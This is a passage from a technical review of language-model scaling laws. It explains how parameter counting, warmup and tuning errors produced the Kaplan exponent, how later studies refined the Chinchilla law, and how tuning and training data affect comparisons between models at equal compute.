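| Count the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fit the learning rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer settings, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The largest step in the correction came from counting the model's last layer, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out of both the parameter count and the compute. This layer turns the network's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Omitting it hardly matters in a large model, since it makes up only 8% of the largest model that Porian and colleagues trained, but it makes up 94% of their smallest.

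Leaving it out made the smallest models seem to need far less compute to train than they did. At low compute budgets, the best model therefore appeared to be a very small one trained on a lot of text. The underestimate of compute disappeared as models grew, so the estimated best size started too low and rose steeply with the budget.

The long warmup caused a similar error. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for models of every size. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters needs only about 100 million tokens, so its training would end about a sixteenth of the way through the warmup. With a small compute budget, a developer could get past the warmup only by training a very small model on more text than it should have needed. Larger budgets removed this constraint, so most additional compute could go into model size. Porian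 and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters, and the exponent fell to 0.60.

Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation accounted for little of the difference between the two scaling laws. When Porian and colleagues decayed the learning rate by the end of every run, the exponent fell only from 0.60 to 0.57. The decay lowered the loss substantially but had little effect on which model size was best.

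The remaining difference came from the optimizer settings. With batches of about 524,000 tokens, the 5-million-parameter model above would adjust its parameters only about 200 times, which is probably too few, so small models again appeared to need extra text. Porian and colleagues searched for the best batch size and learning rate in models of up to about 220 million parameters, then used the trends to choose settings for larger models. They also changed how the optimizer, AdamW, averages information from recent batches, because small batches give noisier signals. With these settings and a constant learning rate, the exponent on RefinedWeb was 0.497.

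All the important errors affected small models most, and extrapolating the fitted line extended them to large ones. In the reproduction of the first law on RefinedWeb, the best number of tokens per parameter ranged from over 1,500 down to 8 across the compute budgets tested. After the corrections, it stayed between 14 and 16. At Chinchilla's compute, more than 20,000 times the largest budget in the main experiments, the corrected law predicted a best model size within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

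The size of each step in the table depends partly on the order of the corrections. When Porian and colleagues used the tuned settings without the first two corrections, the exponent fell from 0.84 to 0.72, a larger drop than the one from 0.57 to 0.50 when tuning came last. The 0.72 exponent is also close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had reached with their adjustment for batch size, which suggests that they had dealt with the batch problem fairly well but not with the other two.

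### An explanation from arithmetic alone

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) reached a similar conclusion with almost no model training. Its argument concerns embedding parameters, which represent each token in the vocabulary as a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues had excluded these parameters when counting model size, partly because the results for models of different depths then fit a single trend more closely.

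Pearce and Song began with the loss formula from the Chinchilla experiments, in which the exponent for total parameters is about 0.5. They then worked out how many embedding parameters models of each size would have. If a network's proportions stay the same, its embedding parameters grow with its width, while its other parameters grow roughly with the cube of the width. Embeddings therefore make up a smaller share of larger models, and are about half of the total in a model with 10 million other parameters. Pearce and Song simulated 20 models covering the same sizes as the first study, removed the embeddings from the count, and fitted a new line. Its exponent was 0.78 when they used Besiroglu and colleagues' constants in the loss formula, and 0.74 with the original constants.

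Data that followed the second law exactly could therefore appear to follow the first. If the parameter count leaves out the embeddings, the relation between the best model size and compute is no longer a power law, but over a limited range of small models it can look like one because a straight line on a logarithmic graph fits it well.

As a check, Pearce and Song trained five very small models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. They also varied the learning rate and its schedule, which produced exponents between 0.46 and 0.58. What they counted therefore mattered more than the schedule, as it did for Porian and colleagues.

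The two studies explain the original result somewhat differently. Pearce and Song can explain 0.73 by the counting error alone, while Porian and colleagues also find a large effect of warmup. Pearce and Song did not look for a warmup effect, and their training runs used about a thousandth of the compute that Porian and colleagues used. The larger experiments are better evidence of how much each error contributed to the original result, while Pearce and Song's calculation is better evidence that the counting error was enough to produce this kind of result by itself.

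Pearce and Song also examined the relation between loss and compute, which matters more for the claim that scale drives progress. In the first law, loss falls as C^−0.057. In the second, the part of the loss above E falls as C^−0.155 or C^−0.178, depending on the constants. These exponents are not directly comparable because the first law has no E, so its exponent describes the decline of the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove. When Pearce and Song fitted the first law's formula to simulated data from the second, with embeddings left out, they obtained exponents of −0.066 and −0.069. The correction therefore did not overturn the finding that loss falls predictably with compute, although a formula without E is risky to extrapolate because its predicted loss approaches zero as compute grows.

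### How firm the corrected law is

The corrected law also contained a mistake. Hoffmann and colleagues' third method gave an exponent of 0.46, with a confidence interval from 0.454 to 0.455. It also implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the other two methods implied about 20, which was also the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from the positions and colours of the points in a published graph and fitted the formula again. They calculated that an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

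Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that the main cause was their fitting program, which had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it found the best fit. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the data term by about 13% for a typical training set. The new fit gave an exponent of 0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter, in agreement with the other two methods.

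The uncertainty is larger than the original paper suggested. Besiroglu and colleagues' 80% confidence interval for the exponent is about 0.05 wide, so with 1,000 times more compute, the best model could have anywhere from about 29 to 40 times more parameters. The first law's figure of 155 times is still far outside that range.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found another problem in the original data. The parameter counts that Hoffmann and colleagues listed differ by up to 15.2% from the counts that a standard formula gives for the same network designs. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the fit with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time.

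Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the best ratio of tokens to parameters but left it constant across compute budgets. Adding the same number to every count, or exaggerating the differences between small and large models, made the ratio rise or fall with compute. This fits the history of the first law, since leaving out the embeddings removes a much larger share of a small model's parameters than of a large one's. Because they reanalysed existing runs, their result supports the analysis of those runs but can't establish that 20 tokens per parameter is right for other data or network designs.

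More recent experiments suggest that the ratio does vary. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, question the assumption that the size and data terms simply add up. If they did, the benefit of extra parameters would not depend on how much text the model sees. In two sets of training runs, one with 404 combinations of size and data and one with 134, they found that increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the separate effects would predict. They therefore add one more constant, k:

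L = E + (A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ)ᵏ

With k = 1, this is the earlier formula. The fitted values of k were between 0.31 and 0.45. The new formula most reduced errors where the model was very large or very small for its data, which had reached several percent. For the largest runs outside the fitted range, it cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% in one set but only from 2.5% to 2.3% in the other. On the original Chinchilla measurements, k was much closer to 1 and the new formula did about as well as the earlier one.

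Raising the sum to a positive power does not change where it is smallest, so the algebra for the best split is the same as before, but the fitted constants are different. In one set of runs, they give an exponent for model size of about 0.55, so the best number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows. In the other, the exponent is about 0.46 and the best ratio rises. With 1,000 times more compute, the best model would have roughly 45 times more parameters in the first case and 25 times more in the second. The results from Videau and colleagues give developers a good reason to measure the best ratio for their own data and network, but they do not support returning to the earlier exponent of 0.73.

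Text quality may be one cause of such differences. DeepSeek reported an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2 and suggested that better data favour larger models. Porian and colleagues found 0.52 on the same collection and suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text. Either way, the best split between parameters and tokens depends on the training recipe, so a developer who improves the data may also need to change the split.

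### Why developers now train past the optimum

Developers train smaller models past the compute-optimal point to reduce the compute needed to run them, which is about two operations per parameter for each token read or written. The formula gives an estimate of when this reduction outweighs the extra training compute. By the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, a model with 35 billion parameters, half of Chinchilla's size, could reach the same loss as Chinchilla if trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens. This is more than 100 tokens per parameter and would take about 30% more training compute than Chinchilla. The smaller model would use 7 × 10¹⁰ fewer FLOP for each token when run, so it would make up for the extra training compute after processing about 2.5 trillion tokens. These figures are approximate, particularly because the formula is less reliable so far from the compute-optimal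 point.

Kaplan and colleagues had already noted that smaller models are useful when the compute needed to run them matters. They also estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more training compute. Their recommended size was wrong, but moderate departures from the best split between model size and training length also require little extra compute under the corrected law. According to Porian and colleagues, Sardana and Frankle included the compute expected for running the model in the calculation and found that it shifts the best choice towards smaller models.

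Training past the optimum has since become common, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models far above 20 tokens per parameter as deliberately overtrained. Even very large models can exceed that ratio. Llama 3.1 405B's estimated training compute of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP implies about 40 tokens per parameter.

This practice makes the opposite error easy. Someone who compared Chinchilla with the hypothetical 35-billion-parameter model by size alone might attribute a gain to a better recipe when it came from more training compute.

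## Whether the smaller or older model was tuned as well

Porian and colleagues showed that the first scaling law was wrong partly because Kaplan and colleagues' warmup and optimizer settings suited large models better than small ones. Uneven tuning can distort any comparison of two models. A model trained with a poor learning rate or batch size ends with a higher loss than its size, data and design allow. If only one of the two models is poorly tuned, some of the difference between them comes from tuning.

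### How poor tuning distorts a comparison

Suppose well-tuned models reach losses of 3.4, 3.2 and 3.0 with 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.2. A researcher tunes the largest model well, but poor settings add 0.05 to the middle model's loss and 0.1 to the smallest model's. The measured losses are 3.5, 3.25 and 3.0. Scale appears to lower the loss by 0.5 over the whole range, but its real effect is 0.4. A line through the three points also predicts a loss of 2.5 at 10²² FLOP, but well-tuned models would need about three times that much compute to reach it.

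The direction of the error depends on which model has the poor settings. If poor settings raise the loss by the same amount at every size, all the models look worse but the slope is still right. If they mainly raise the loss of the largest model, the researcher underestimates the effect of scale.

When an old and a new design are trained with equal compute, tuning the old one poorly makes the new one look better than it is. Tuning and design are both part of the recipe, so the total gain credited to the recipe may still be right. But a developer could have gotten part of that gain by tuning the old design better.

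Small errors in loss matter because loss falls slowly as compute grows. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the exponent relating the two can be as low as 0.05. With that exponent, a 2% change in loss translates into a 40% change in estimated compute.

### Older designs that caught up

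Researchers who propose a new design tune it as they develop it, but they often take the old design's results from earlier papers. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tuned old and new designs in the same way. They compared the LSTM with two newer designs that had beaten it in published tests: the recurrent highway network, and NAS, which came out of an automated search. A tuning program looked for the best settings for each design at each model size. On Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of text, the perplexities (lower is better) changed as follows:

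| Design | Earlier published result | After the same tuning, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million parameters) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24 million parameters) | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 (25 million parameters) | 59.7 |

In the published results, the newer designs were about 4 and 5 points ahead of the LSTM. When all three were tuned the same way, the LSTM led both by more than the 1 point that Melis and colleagues considered a reliable difference. Its lead was larger on a second collection, WikiText-2, and it roughly tied with the recurrent highway network on a third. The recurrent highway network improved less than the LSTM, probably because its developers had already tuned it more.

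In one part of this experiment, Melis and colleagues ran one-layer LSTMs on WikiText-2 with the settings they had found for Penn Treebank. Perplexity was 83.2 with 10 million parameters and 76.3 with 24 million, a gap of 6.9. When they tuned the models on WikiText-2, the figures were 69.1 and 65.9, a gap of 3.2. The Penn Treebank settings hurt both models but hurt the smaller one more, which more than doubled the apparent benefit of size. This is a single pair of models on a small dataset, where preventing overfitting matters more than it does in modern pretraining.

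Two years later, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) found a similar problem with BERT, a Google transformer that learns by filling in hidden words. Models with new training objectives and designs had soon surpassed it. *RoBERTa* repeated BERT's pretraining with different settings and found that Google had trained it far too little. The improved version matched or exceeded every model published after BERT, which raised doubts about where the later models' gains had come from.

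RoBERTa kept BERT's architecture but used 160 gigabytes of text, more than ten times as much, according to *Medical Concept Normalization in a Low-Resource Setting* (2024). *Neural Models for Source Code Synthesis and Completion* (2024) reports that Liu and colleagues also trained for longer, on longer passages and with batches of up to about 8,000 sequences instead of 256. They hid different words on each pass through the text and dropped BERT's second objective, predicting whether one passage followed another. Longer training on more text is an increase in scale, while the other changes belong to the recipe. New designs had therefore received credit for gains that the old architecture could match with more scale and better settings. RoBERTa's final scores reflect both scale and recipe, so they can't show how much each contributed.

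A shared set of training settings can also put the new design at a disadvantage. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 40 published changes to the transformer using the same code and settings, with roughly equal parameters or compute. The baseline had 223 million parameters and trained on about 34 billion tokens. Most of the changes made no meaningful difference.

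Some of the changes that did help were minor, such as a different activation function (the simple operation that each unit applies to its input). Others added parameters or slowed the model, in one case by almost 40%, so part of their benefit may have come from scale. Several of the other helpful changes originated in the codebase that Narang and colleagues used. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied approved it, so faulty reimplementation probably doesn't explain why the remaining changes failed to help.

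Narang and colleagues kept the settings fixed to test whether each change helped without further tuning. Most changes did not help. Some might have helped with their own settings, so this result is weaker evidence against the new designs than Melis and colleagues' result.

The same limitation applies to *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the exercise with newer modifications and models of 1.2 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues trained the baseline three times to measure how much scores vary by chance. Of 19 modifications, only two passed a strict test for improvement, and they raised the average score on 12 benchmarks by less than one percentage point. One of the two failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters, though Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that different settings might have stabilized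 it.

### Why small models need more tuning

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that poor tuning hurts the performance of small models much more than that of large ones. Because the effect is unequal, it can bend a scaling curve. They trained about 3,800 models in seven sizes, from 4 million to 268 million parameters. For each model they drew seven settings at random, including the learning rate, batch size, warmup length and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters during training. They fitted scaling laws to the best results from models of up to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on the larger ones.

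The number of configurations they tried at each size decided whether they could find a law:

| Configurations per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No law visible |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate a law |
| 64 | Law visible, but poor predictions for larger models |
| 256 | Accurate law |

Other choices improved the predictions, but the law was recognizable without them. Tuning separately for each combination of model size and training length halved the squared error, and lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut it by 98%.

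Lourie and colleagues measured loss in bits per character, which makes it comparable across tokenizers. Only 7.9% of the random configurations came within 0.1 bits of the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random configurations therefore has about a 28% chance of getting this close with the small model and a 73% chance with the large one. But 0.1 bits is a loose standard compared with the precision of the most accurate law, which predicted the losses of the 268-million-parameter models to within about 0.004 bits. That precision helps explain why the fit needed hundreds of configurations per size.

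One reason for the difference may be that settings mainly affect the part of the loss that training can remove. Lourie and colleagues expressed this idea by adding a penalty to the usual scaling law. In slightly simplified form, it is

L = E + (A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ)(1 + p)

where p is zero for the best settings and grows as the settings get worse. A penalty of 10% adds 0.1 to the loss of a model whose removable loss is 1.0, but only 0.03 if the removable loss is 0.3. Growing the model and its training data together shrinks the removable part, so the same mistake costs less. When Lourie and colleagues applied the same penalty function at every size, their squared error for the largest models was about half what it was when they ignored the settings. None of their more complicated versions described the effect of the settings fully.

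Fewer hyperparameters also seem to matter in larger models. Near the best configuration, the excess loss grows roughly with the square of the distance from it, but it barely changes in some directions. Lourie and colleagues call the number of directions that matter the effective number of hyperparameters, γ. The share of configurations with an excess loss below g is then proportional to g^(γ/2), and the expected excess after M random tries shrinks as M^(−2/γ), if random variation between runs is small.

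Halving the excess takes four times as many tries if γ is 4, twice as many if it is 2, and 1.4 times as many if it is 1. In the experiments, γ fell to about 1 as models grew, but longer training affected it much less. Lourie and colleagues don't know why γ depends on model size, and they suspect the pattern might change if developers used a different rule to adjust the settings for model size.

Errors at the smallest size also strongly affect extrapolation. Suppose a straight line is fitted on logarithmic axes to models with about 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, then extended to 268 million. By Lourie and colleagues' formula, a loss that is 1% too high at 4 million parameters makes the predicted loss about 1.1% too low. The same error lowers the prediction by only 0.2% at 8 million parameters and raises it by 1.6% at 34 million. Poor tuning of the smallest models therefore makes scale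 look more powerful, while poor tuning of the largest fitted models makes it look weaker.

Lourie and colleagues also tried six ways of counting parameters, with and without the embeddings, the last layer and an allowance for attention, and all six gave reasonable laws. Porian and colleagues and Pearce and Song had found that counting explained much of the error in the first scaling law, but both results can be right because the studies measured different things. The earlier studies measured how the best model size grows with compute, while Lourie and colleagues mainly measured how well a law predicts loss. If parameters are counted differently, the fitted constants can change too and still give good predictions over a limited range. A law can therefore predict the loss of a somewhat larger model accurately and still give a poor split of compute for a much larger one.

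### A test case: where to put normalization

Lourie and colleagues applied their method to the question of where to put a transformer's normalization layers, which had taken the field nearly three years to settle. These layers rescale the numbers passing through the network to keep them in a steady range. The original design put them after each block of the network (post-norm), which made training delicate. In 2018, other researchers moved them in front of each block (pre-norm). A 2019 study mostly favoured pre-norm but found post-norm better for translation between languages with plenty of training text. Theoretical work in 2020 settled the question in favour of pre-norm.

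Lourie and colleagues trained small models with 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters. They trained 128 pre-norm configurations at each size. For post-norm, they trained about 510 configurations at each of the two smaller sizes and 128 at the largest. All of this took about as much compute as five training runs of a billion-parameter model.

Lourie and colleagues found that post-norm was harder to tune than pre-norm at every size they tested. Even at 134 million parameters, many post-norm configurations clustered around a clearly worse loss. Pre-norm also improved faster with scale over the tested range. Beyond that range, post-norm eventually overtakes pre-norm if each design has its own value of E, the loss that no amount of scale removes, but pre-norm stays ahead if both share the same value. Lourie and colleagues put more trust in the results within the tested range, because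 estimates of E varied widely from one sample of runs to another.

Post-norm had four times as many tries as pre-norm at the two smaller sizes, so unequal effort can't explain pre-norm's lead there. At the largest size they had the same number, but post-norm probably needed more, and Lourie and colleagues think that further tuning would improve post-norm's scaling law. Fair tuning could mean giving each design the same number of tries or getting equally close to each design's best settings. Ease of tuning is an advantage for a developer with a limited budget, even though it would disappear in a comparison of perfectly tuned models. Lourie and colleagues also knew the accepted answer in advance, so a correct prediction about an open question would be stronger evidence for their method.

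### Optimizers and the large model that lacks tuning

AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, and developers of many rival optimizers claim that theirs train models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, traced much of this advantage to weak baselines. Several of the earlier papers had run AdamW with a learning rate from GPT-3's published recipe. By changing only the learning rate, Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters, a speedup as large as most of those claimed for the rivals.

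Comparing optimizers under the same settings would have been unfair because their best settings differ. The best weight decay, for example, was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers separately, changing one setting at a time and keeping each change that clearly lowered the loss. They defined an optimizer's speedup as the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number that optimizer needs.

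No other optimizer tested was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest, such as Muon and Soap, adjust whole matrices of parameters together. Their speedup fell to about 1.1 times in models with 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon's average benchmark score was 66.98%, slightly below AdamW's 67.15%. Wen and colleagues' fitted curves predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

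Qiu and colleagues argue that poor tuning probably caused the decline too, but in the large models trained with the new optimizers. They tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million parameters, then adjusted the learning rate and weight decay for larger models using rules they had worked out for that optimizer. Muon, Soap and a third optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When Qiu and colleagues kept the settings constant across model sizes, the advantage quickly vanished. When they used a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's speedup fell below 1.1 times in the largest model.

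This explanation is plausible because Wen and colleagues predicted their settings for 1.2 billion parameters from smaller models and checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW, so Muon may have been further from its best settings than AdamW. Differences in batch size and training length don't explain the disagreement, since Wen and colleagues used larger batches and, for some models, much more data per parameter, both of which should have increased Muon's speedup. Nobody has repeated Wen and colleagues' largest runs with Qiu and colleagues' rules, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from tuning.

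A larger model may be poorly tuned if its developer keeps the settings used for a smaller one. Lourie and colleagues found that larger models tolerate poor settings better, but they used only AdamW, and their largest model had less than a fifth of the parameters of Qiu and colleagues' largest. Even if the range of good settings widens as models grow, it can also move, which may leave the old settings outside it.

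### How common the problem is

Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, reviewed 51 papers on scaling and recorded which details they reported. Many left out information that another researcher would need to reproduce the result:

| Detail | Papers that omitted it, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Training set-up | 11 |
| Definitions of the variables | 15 |
| Evaluation method | 22 |
| Curve-fitting method | 23 |
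| Analysis code | 32 |
| Scores or saved models | 34 |

Six of the papers didn't fit a numerical scaling law, so they may have had no curve fitting to describe. At least 17 others fitted a law without explaining how. When a paper leaves out such details, readers can't check whether the researchers tuned the small models well, though its results may still be right.

Li and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to their own models, with 12 million to 1 billion parameters, and to data from two earlier studies. The best learning rate was 0.004 for their smallest models and 0.001 for their largest. When they used one learning rate for every size instead of searching for the best at each, the fitted law changed greatly. Yet a fixed rate of 0.004 gave the closest match to the law from the Chinchilla study, so poorly tuned models can still produce a result that agrees with an accepted law.

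The recommended ratio of tokens to parameters also changed substantially when Li and colleagues kept only models with up to about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues, who fitted an accurate law to even smaller models, attribute such failures to insufficient tuning. When Li and colleagues fitted a law to Porian and colleagues' runs, leaving embeddings out of the parameter count changed the law substantially, and the difference grew at larger scales. This supports the view that how parameters are counted affects the recommended split between parameters and tokens, even when it hardly affects predictions of loss at nearby scales.

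The tests by Narang and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues come closer to counting actual errors, but they concern claims for new recipes, as does the work on optimizers. Wen and colleagues list the claimed speedups of five optimizers they tested. Four were claimed to give a twofold speedup, but none of those four reached it. The fifth claim, a 1.4-fold speedup for Soap, was closest to what Wen and colleagues measured, and Soap's developers had tuned AdamW separately.

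None of these studies counted how often a badly tuned small model led researchers to overestimate the effect of scale. Such a count would require many new training runs, because two-thirds of the papers in Li and colleagues' survey provide neither scores nor saved models.

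## Data against model design at equal compute

Careful tuning makes a comparison between two recipes fair, but it doesn't show which part of the better recipe helped. Between 2019 and 2025, developers of open models changed both model design and training text. Epoch AI notes that earlier estimates of software progress mostly left out data quality. Researchers separate the effects of data and model design by holding compute fixed and changing the data, the model or both.

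### Why loss cannot rank training data

A shared test text can favour whichever model was trained on similar text. Suppose two models use equal compute, but one trains on forum posts and the other on textbooks. On new forum posts, the forum model might have a loss of 3.0 and the textbook model 3.3, while on new textbook pages the figures might be reversed. Neither result shows which model learned more. Testing each model on its own kind of text would be worse, because a developer could then lower the loss just by choosing repetitive text.

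*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses OpenAI's test of 13 base models on the same held-out text from its own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. But a model trained on more code of this kind would have a lower loss on this text even if it had improved at nothing else.

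Researchers who compare training data therefore usually rely on benchmarks, at least as a check. Benchmark scores and loss can give different results for the same filter. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites work by Saada and colleagues in which selecting text with a quality classifier could raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss on high-quality text.

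### Seven model recipes crossed with seven text collections

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one published open recipe and one public text collection. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and differ in their optimizers, normalization, activation functions, starting parameter values and ways of representing word order. The oldest collection is OpenWebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest is Ultra-FineWeb, whose developers filtered far larger web crawls with a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model.

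Patel and Han trained models with different combinations of datasets and model recipes, using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that are mostly multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements produced a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 for data and 3.7 for model recipes. Neither gain comes from scale, because compute was equal.

Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times the gain from model design (12.0 divided by 3.7). If credit is split in proportion to the logarithms of the gains, data gets about 66% and model design 34%, so data contributed roughly twice as much.

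Patel and Han compared scores across the grid at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to see whether the gains from newer text and newer model recipes depend on each other. If they didn't, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text would add the same number of points under every model recipe. An additive formula, which assumes this, explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the newer text mostly helped old and new recipes by similar amounts.

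The other 12% could be a real interaction or chance. Patel and Han ran several seeds (random starting points) for some estimates but only one for each cell of the grid, so they can't tell the two apart. Chance can matter a good deal at this level of detail. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained much larger models three times each and found that, for some text collections, scores on most benchmarks had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points between runs.

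Patel and Han put the joint gain from data and models at 1.57 times a year. Over six years this compounds to a factor of about 15, while multiplying the two headline gains, 12.0 and 3.7, gives about 44. These figures need not match, because gains that add in score multiply in compute only if the score rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. An annual rate can also depend less on the first and last years than a comparison of endpoints does. Still, the gap is a good reason not to multiply the headline gains.

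The compute budgets are also tiny. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP trains a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues put the largest current pretraining runs near 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 50 million times as much. Nobody can repeat the grid at that scale, though regressions on the data composition of released models offer indirect evidence.

Limited tuning could bias the comparison in either direction, since published settings may suit one year's text or model size better than another's. The choice of benchmarks probably favours data over model design, because modern filters tend to keep clear, explanatory text, which suits the short factual and common-sense questions in OLMES. The gain of 12.0 might be smaller on long programming tasks or in conversation.

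### One model, many training sets

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) used larger models and varied only the training text. They kept the training recipe fixed at each of five scales, from 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Most of the text came from a pool of 240 trillion tokens they extracted from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their main measure, CORE, is an average over 22 tasks, scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

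Some very ordinary choices had large effects:

| Choice, with model and compute fixed | CORE scores |
|---|---|
| Extracting text from web pages (1.4 billion parameters) | Common Crawl's own extraction 20.7, a stricter program 24.5 |
| Filtering (1.4 billion parameters) | Simple rules 27.5, a language model as judge 28.6, a word-pair classifier 30.2 |
| Examples the classifier learns to prefer (6.9 billion parameters) | OpenWebText2 34.7, Wikipedia 35.7, instructions and explanations 41.0 |
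| Share of documents kept (6.9 billion parameters) | 20% 38.7, 15% 39.8, 10% 41.0 |

The best classifier was trained on instructions with answers and on popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. These resemble benchmark questions more than an encyclopedia does, so the filter may have selected text that suits the tests. Li, Fang and colleagues did rule out the possibility that the scores came from benchmark questions in the training text. They removed passages that matched questions from MMLU and HellaSwag and retrained the model. Its scores rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7% on MMLU and from 77.9% to 78.4% on HellaSwag.

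The 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 44.1 on CORE and 38.3% on MMLU after training on 140 billion tokens from the filtered collection, DCLM-Baseline. When trained on 280 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a strong competing collection of educational web pages, it scored 41.9 and 37.3%. DCLM-Baseline therefore produced better results on both tests with half the training compute.

In a more famous result, a model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from DCLM-Baseline, came close to Meta's Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less compute. It scored 63.7% on MMLU, against 66.2% for Llama. The 6.6-fold difference is not a compute-equivalent gain from data, because Llama still scored higher and the data, settings and final training stages all differed. Meta also trained Llama on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, far past the compute-optimal ratio, which makes its compute look inefficient. Meta's text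 may have been worse, in which case its extra compute may have added more than the 2.5 points between the two scores.

A change that improves one dataset can also worsen another that has already been improved. Adding books, Wikipedia, code and other selected sources raised CORE by 2.2 points for C4, an older and more loosely filtered web collection, but lowered it by 1.2 points for DCLM-Baseline. Similarly, *AutoData* (2026) reports that applying the DCLM-Baseline filter to text that others had already curated made the loss worse at every model size tested. Multiplying the published gains of several filters would therefore overestimate their combined effect.

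### Whether the best data for small models is best for large ones

Patel and Han's result matters for larger models only if the text that works better for small models also works better for large ones. Li, Fang and colleagues compared ten ways of preparing data at several model sizes. Scores from models of about 400 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 6.9 billion. The correlation was 0.96 for models of 1.4 billion parameters and 0.98 for 2.8 billion. This is encouraging, but the correlation across ten quite different methods can be high even if the smaller models rank similar methods in the wrong order.

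Magnusson and colleagues measured those mistakes directly. They trained models on 25 text collections at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds and 100 tokens per parameter. For each of the 300 pairs of collections, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better model at the largest size. When the small models had 150 million parameters, it did in about 80% of pairs.

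Training a model of this size on 100 tokens per parameter takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, close to Patel and Han's largest budget. The 1-billion-parameter models took about 50 times as much, so *DataDecide* is fairly direct evidence about what happens just beyond Patel and Han's range. Most pairs of collections keep their order, but about 60 change places. Fitting scaling laws to several small models could in principle predict a reversal, but it did no better than ranking the collections at one small size. Magnusson and colleagues saw the fitted trends cross often but found it hard to distinguish true crossings from noise.

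The compute needed to tell which text is better depends on the test. Results from small models were enough to rank collections on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, with a hundred-thousandth of the final compute, while HellaSwag needed far more. Recording the probability a model gave to the correct answer, instead of whether it chose that answer, often helped. With this measure, results at 0.01% of the final compute correctly predicted the better collection in more than 80% of pairs on several benchmarks, including MMLU.

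Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that Magnusson and colleagues used the same settings for every collection at a given size, even though different text can need a different learning rate. In one test, Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM-Baseline and another on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. DCLM-Baseline did better at one learning rate, and the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one.

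They explain the reversal with a single training step. If the learning rate is η, the step changes the test loss by approximately

−ηg + η²h/2

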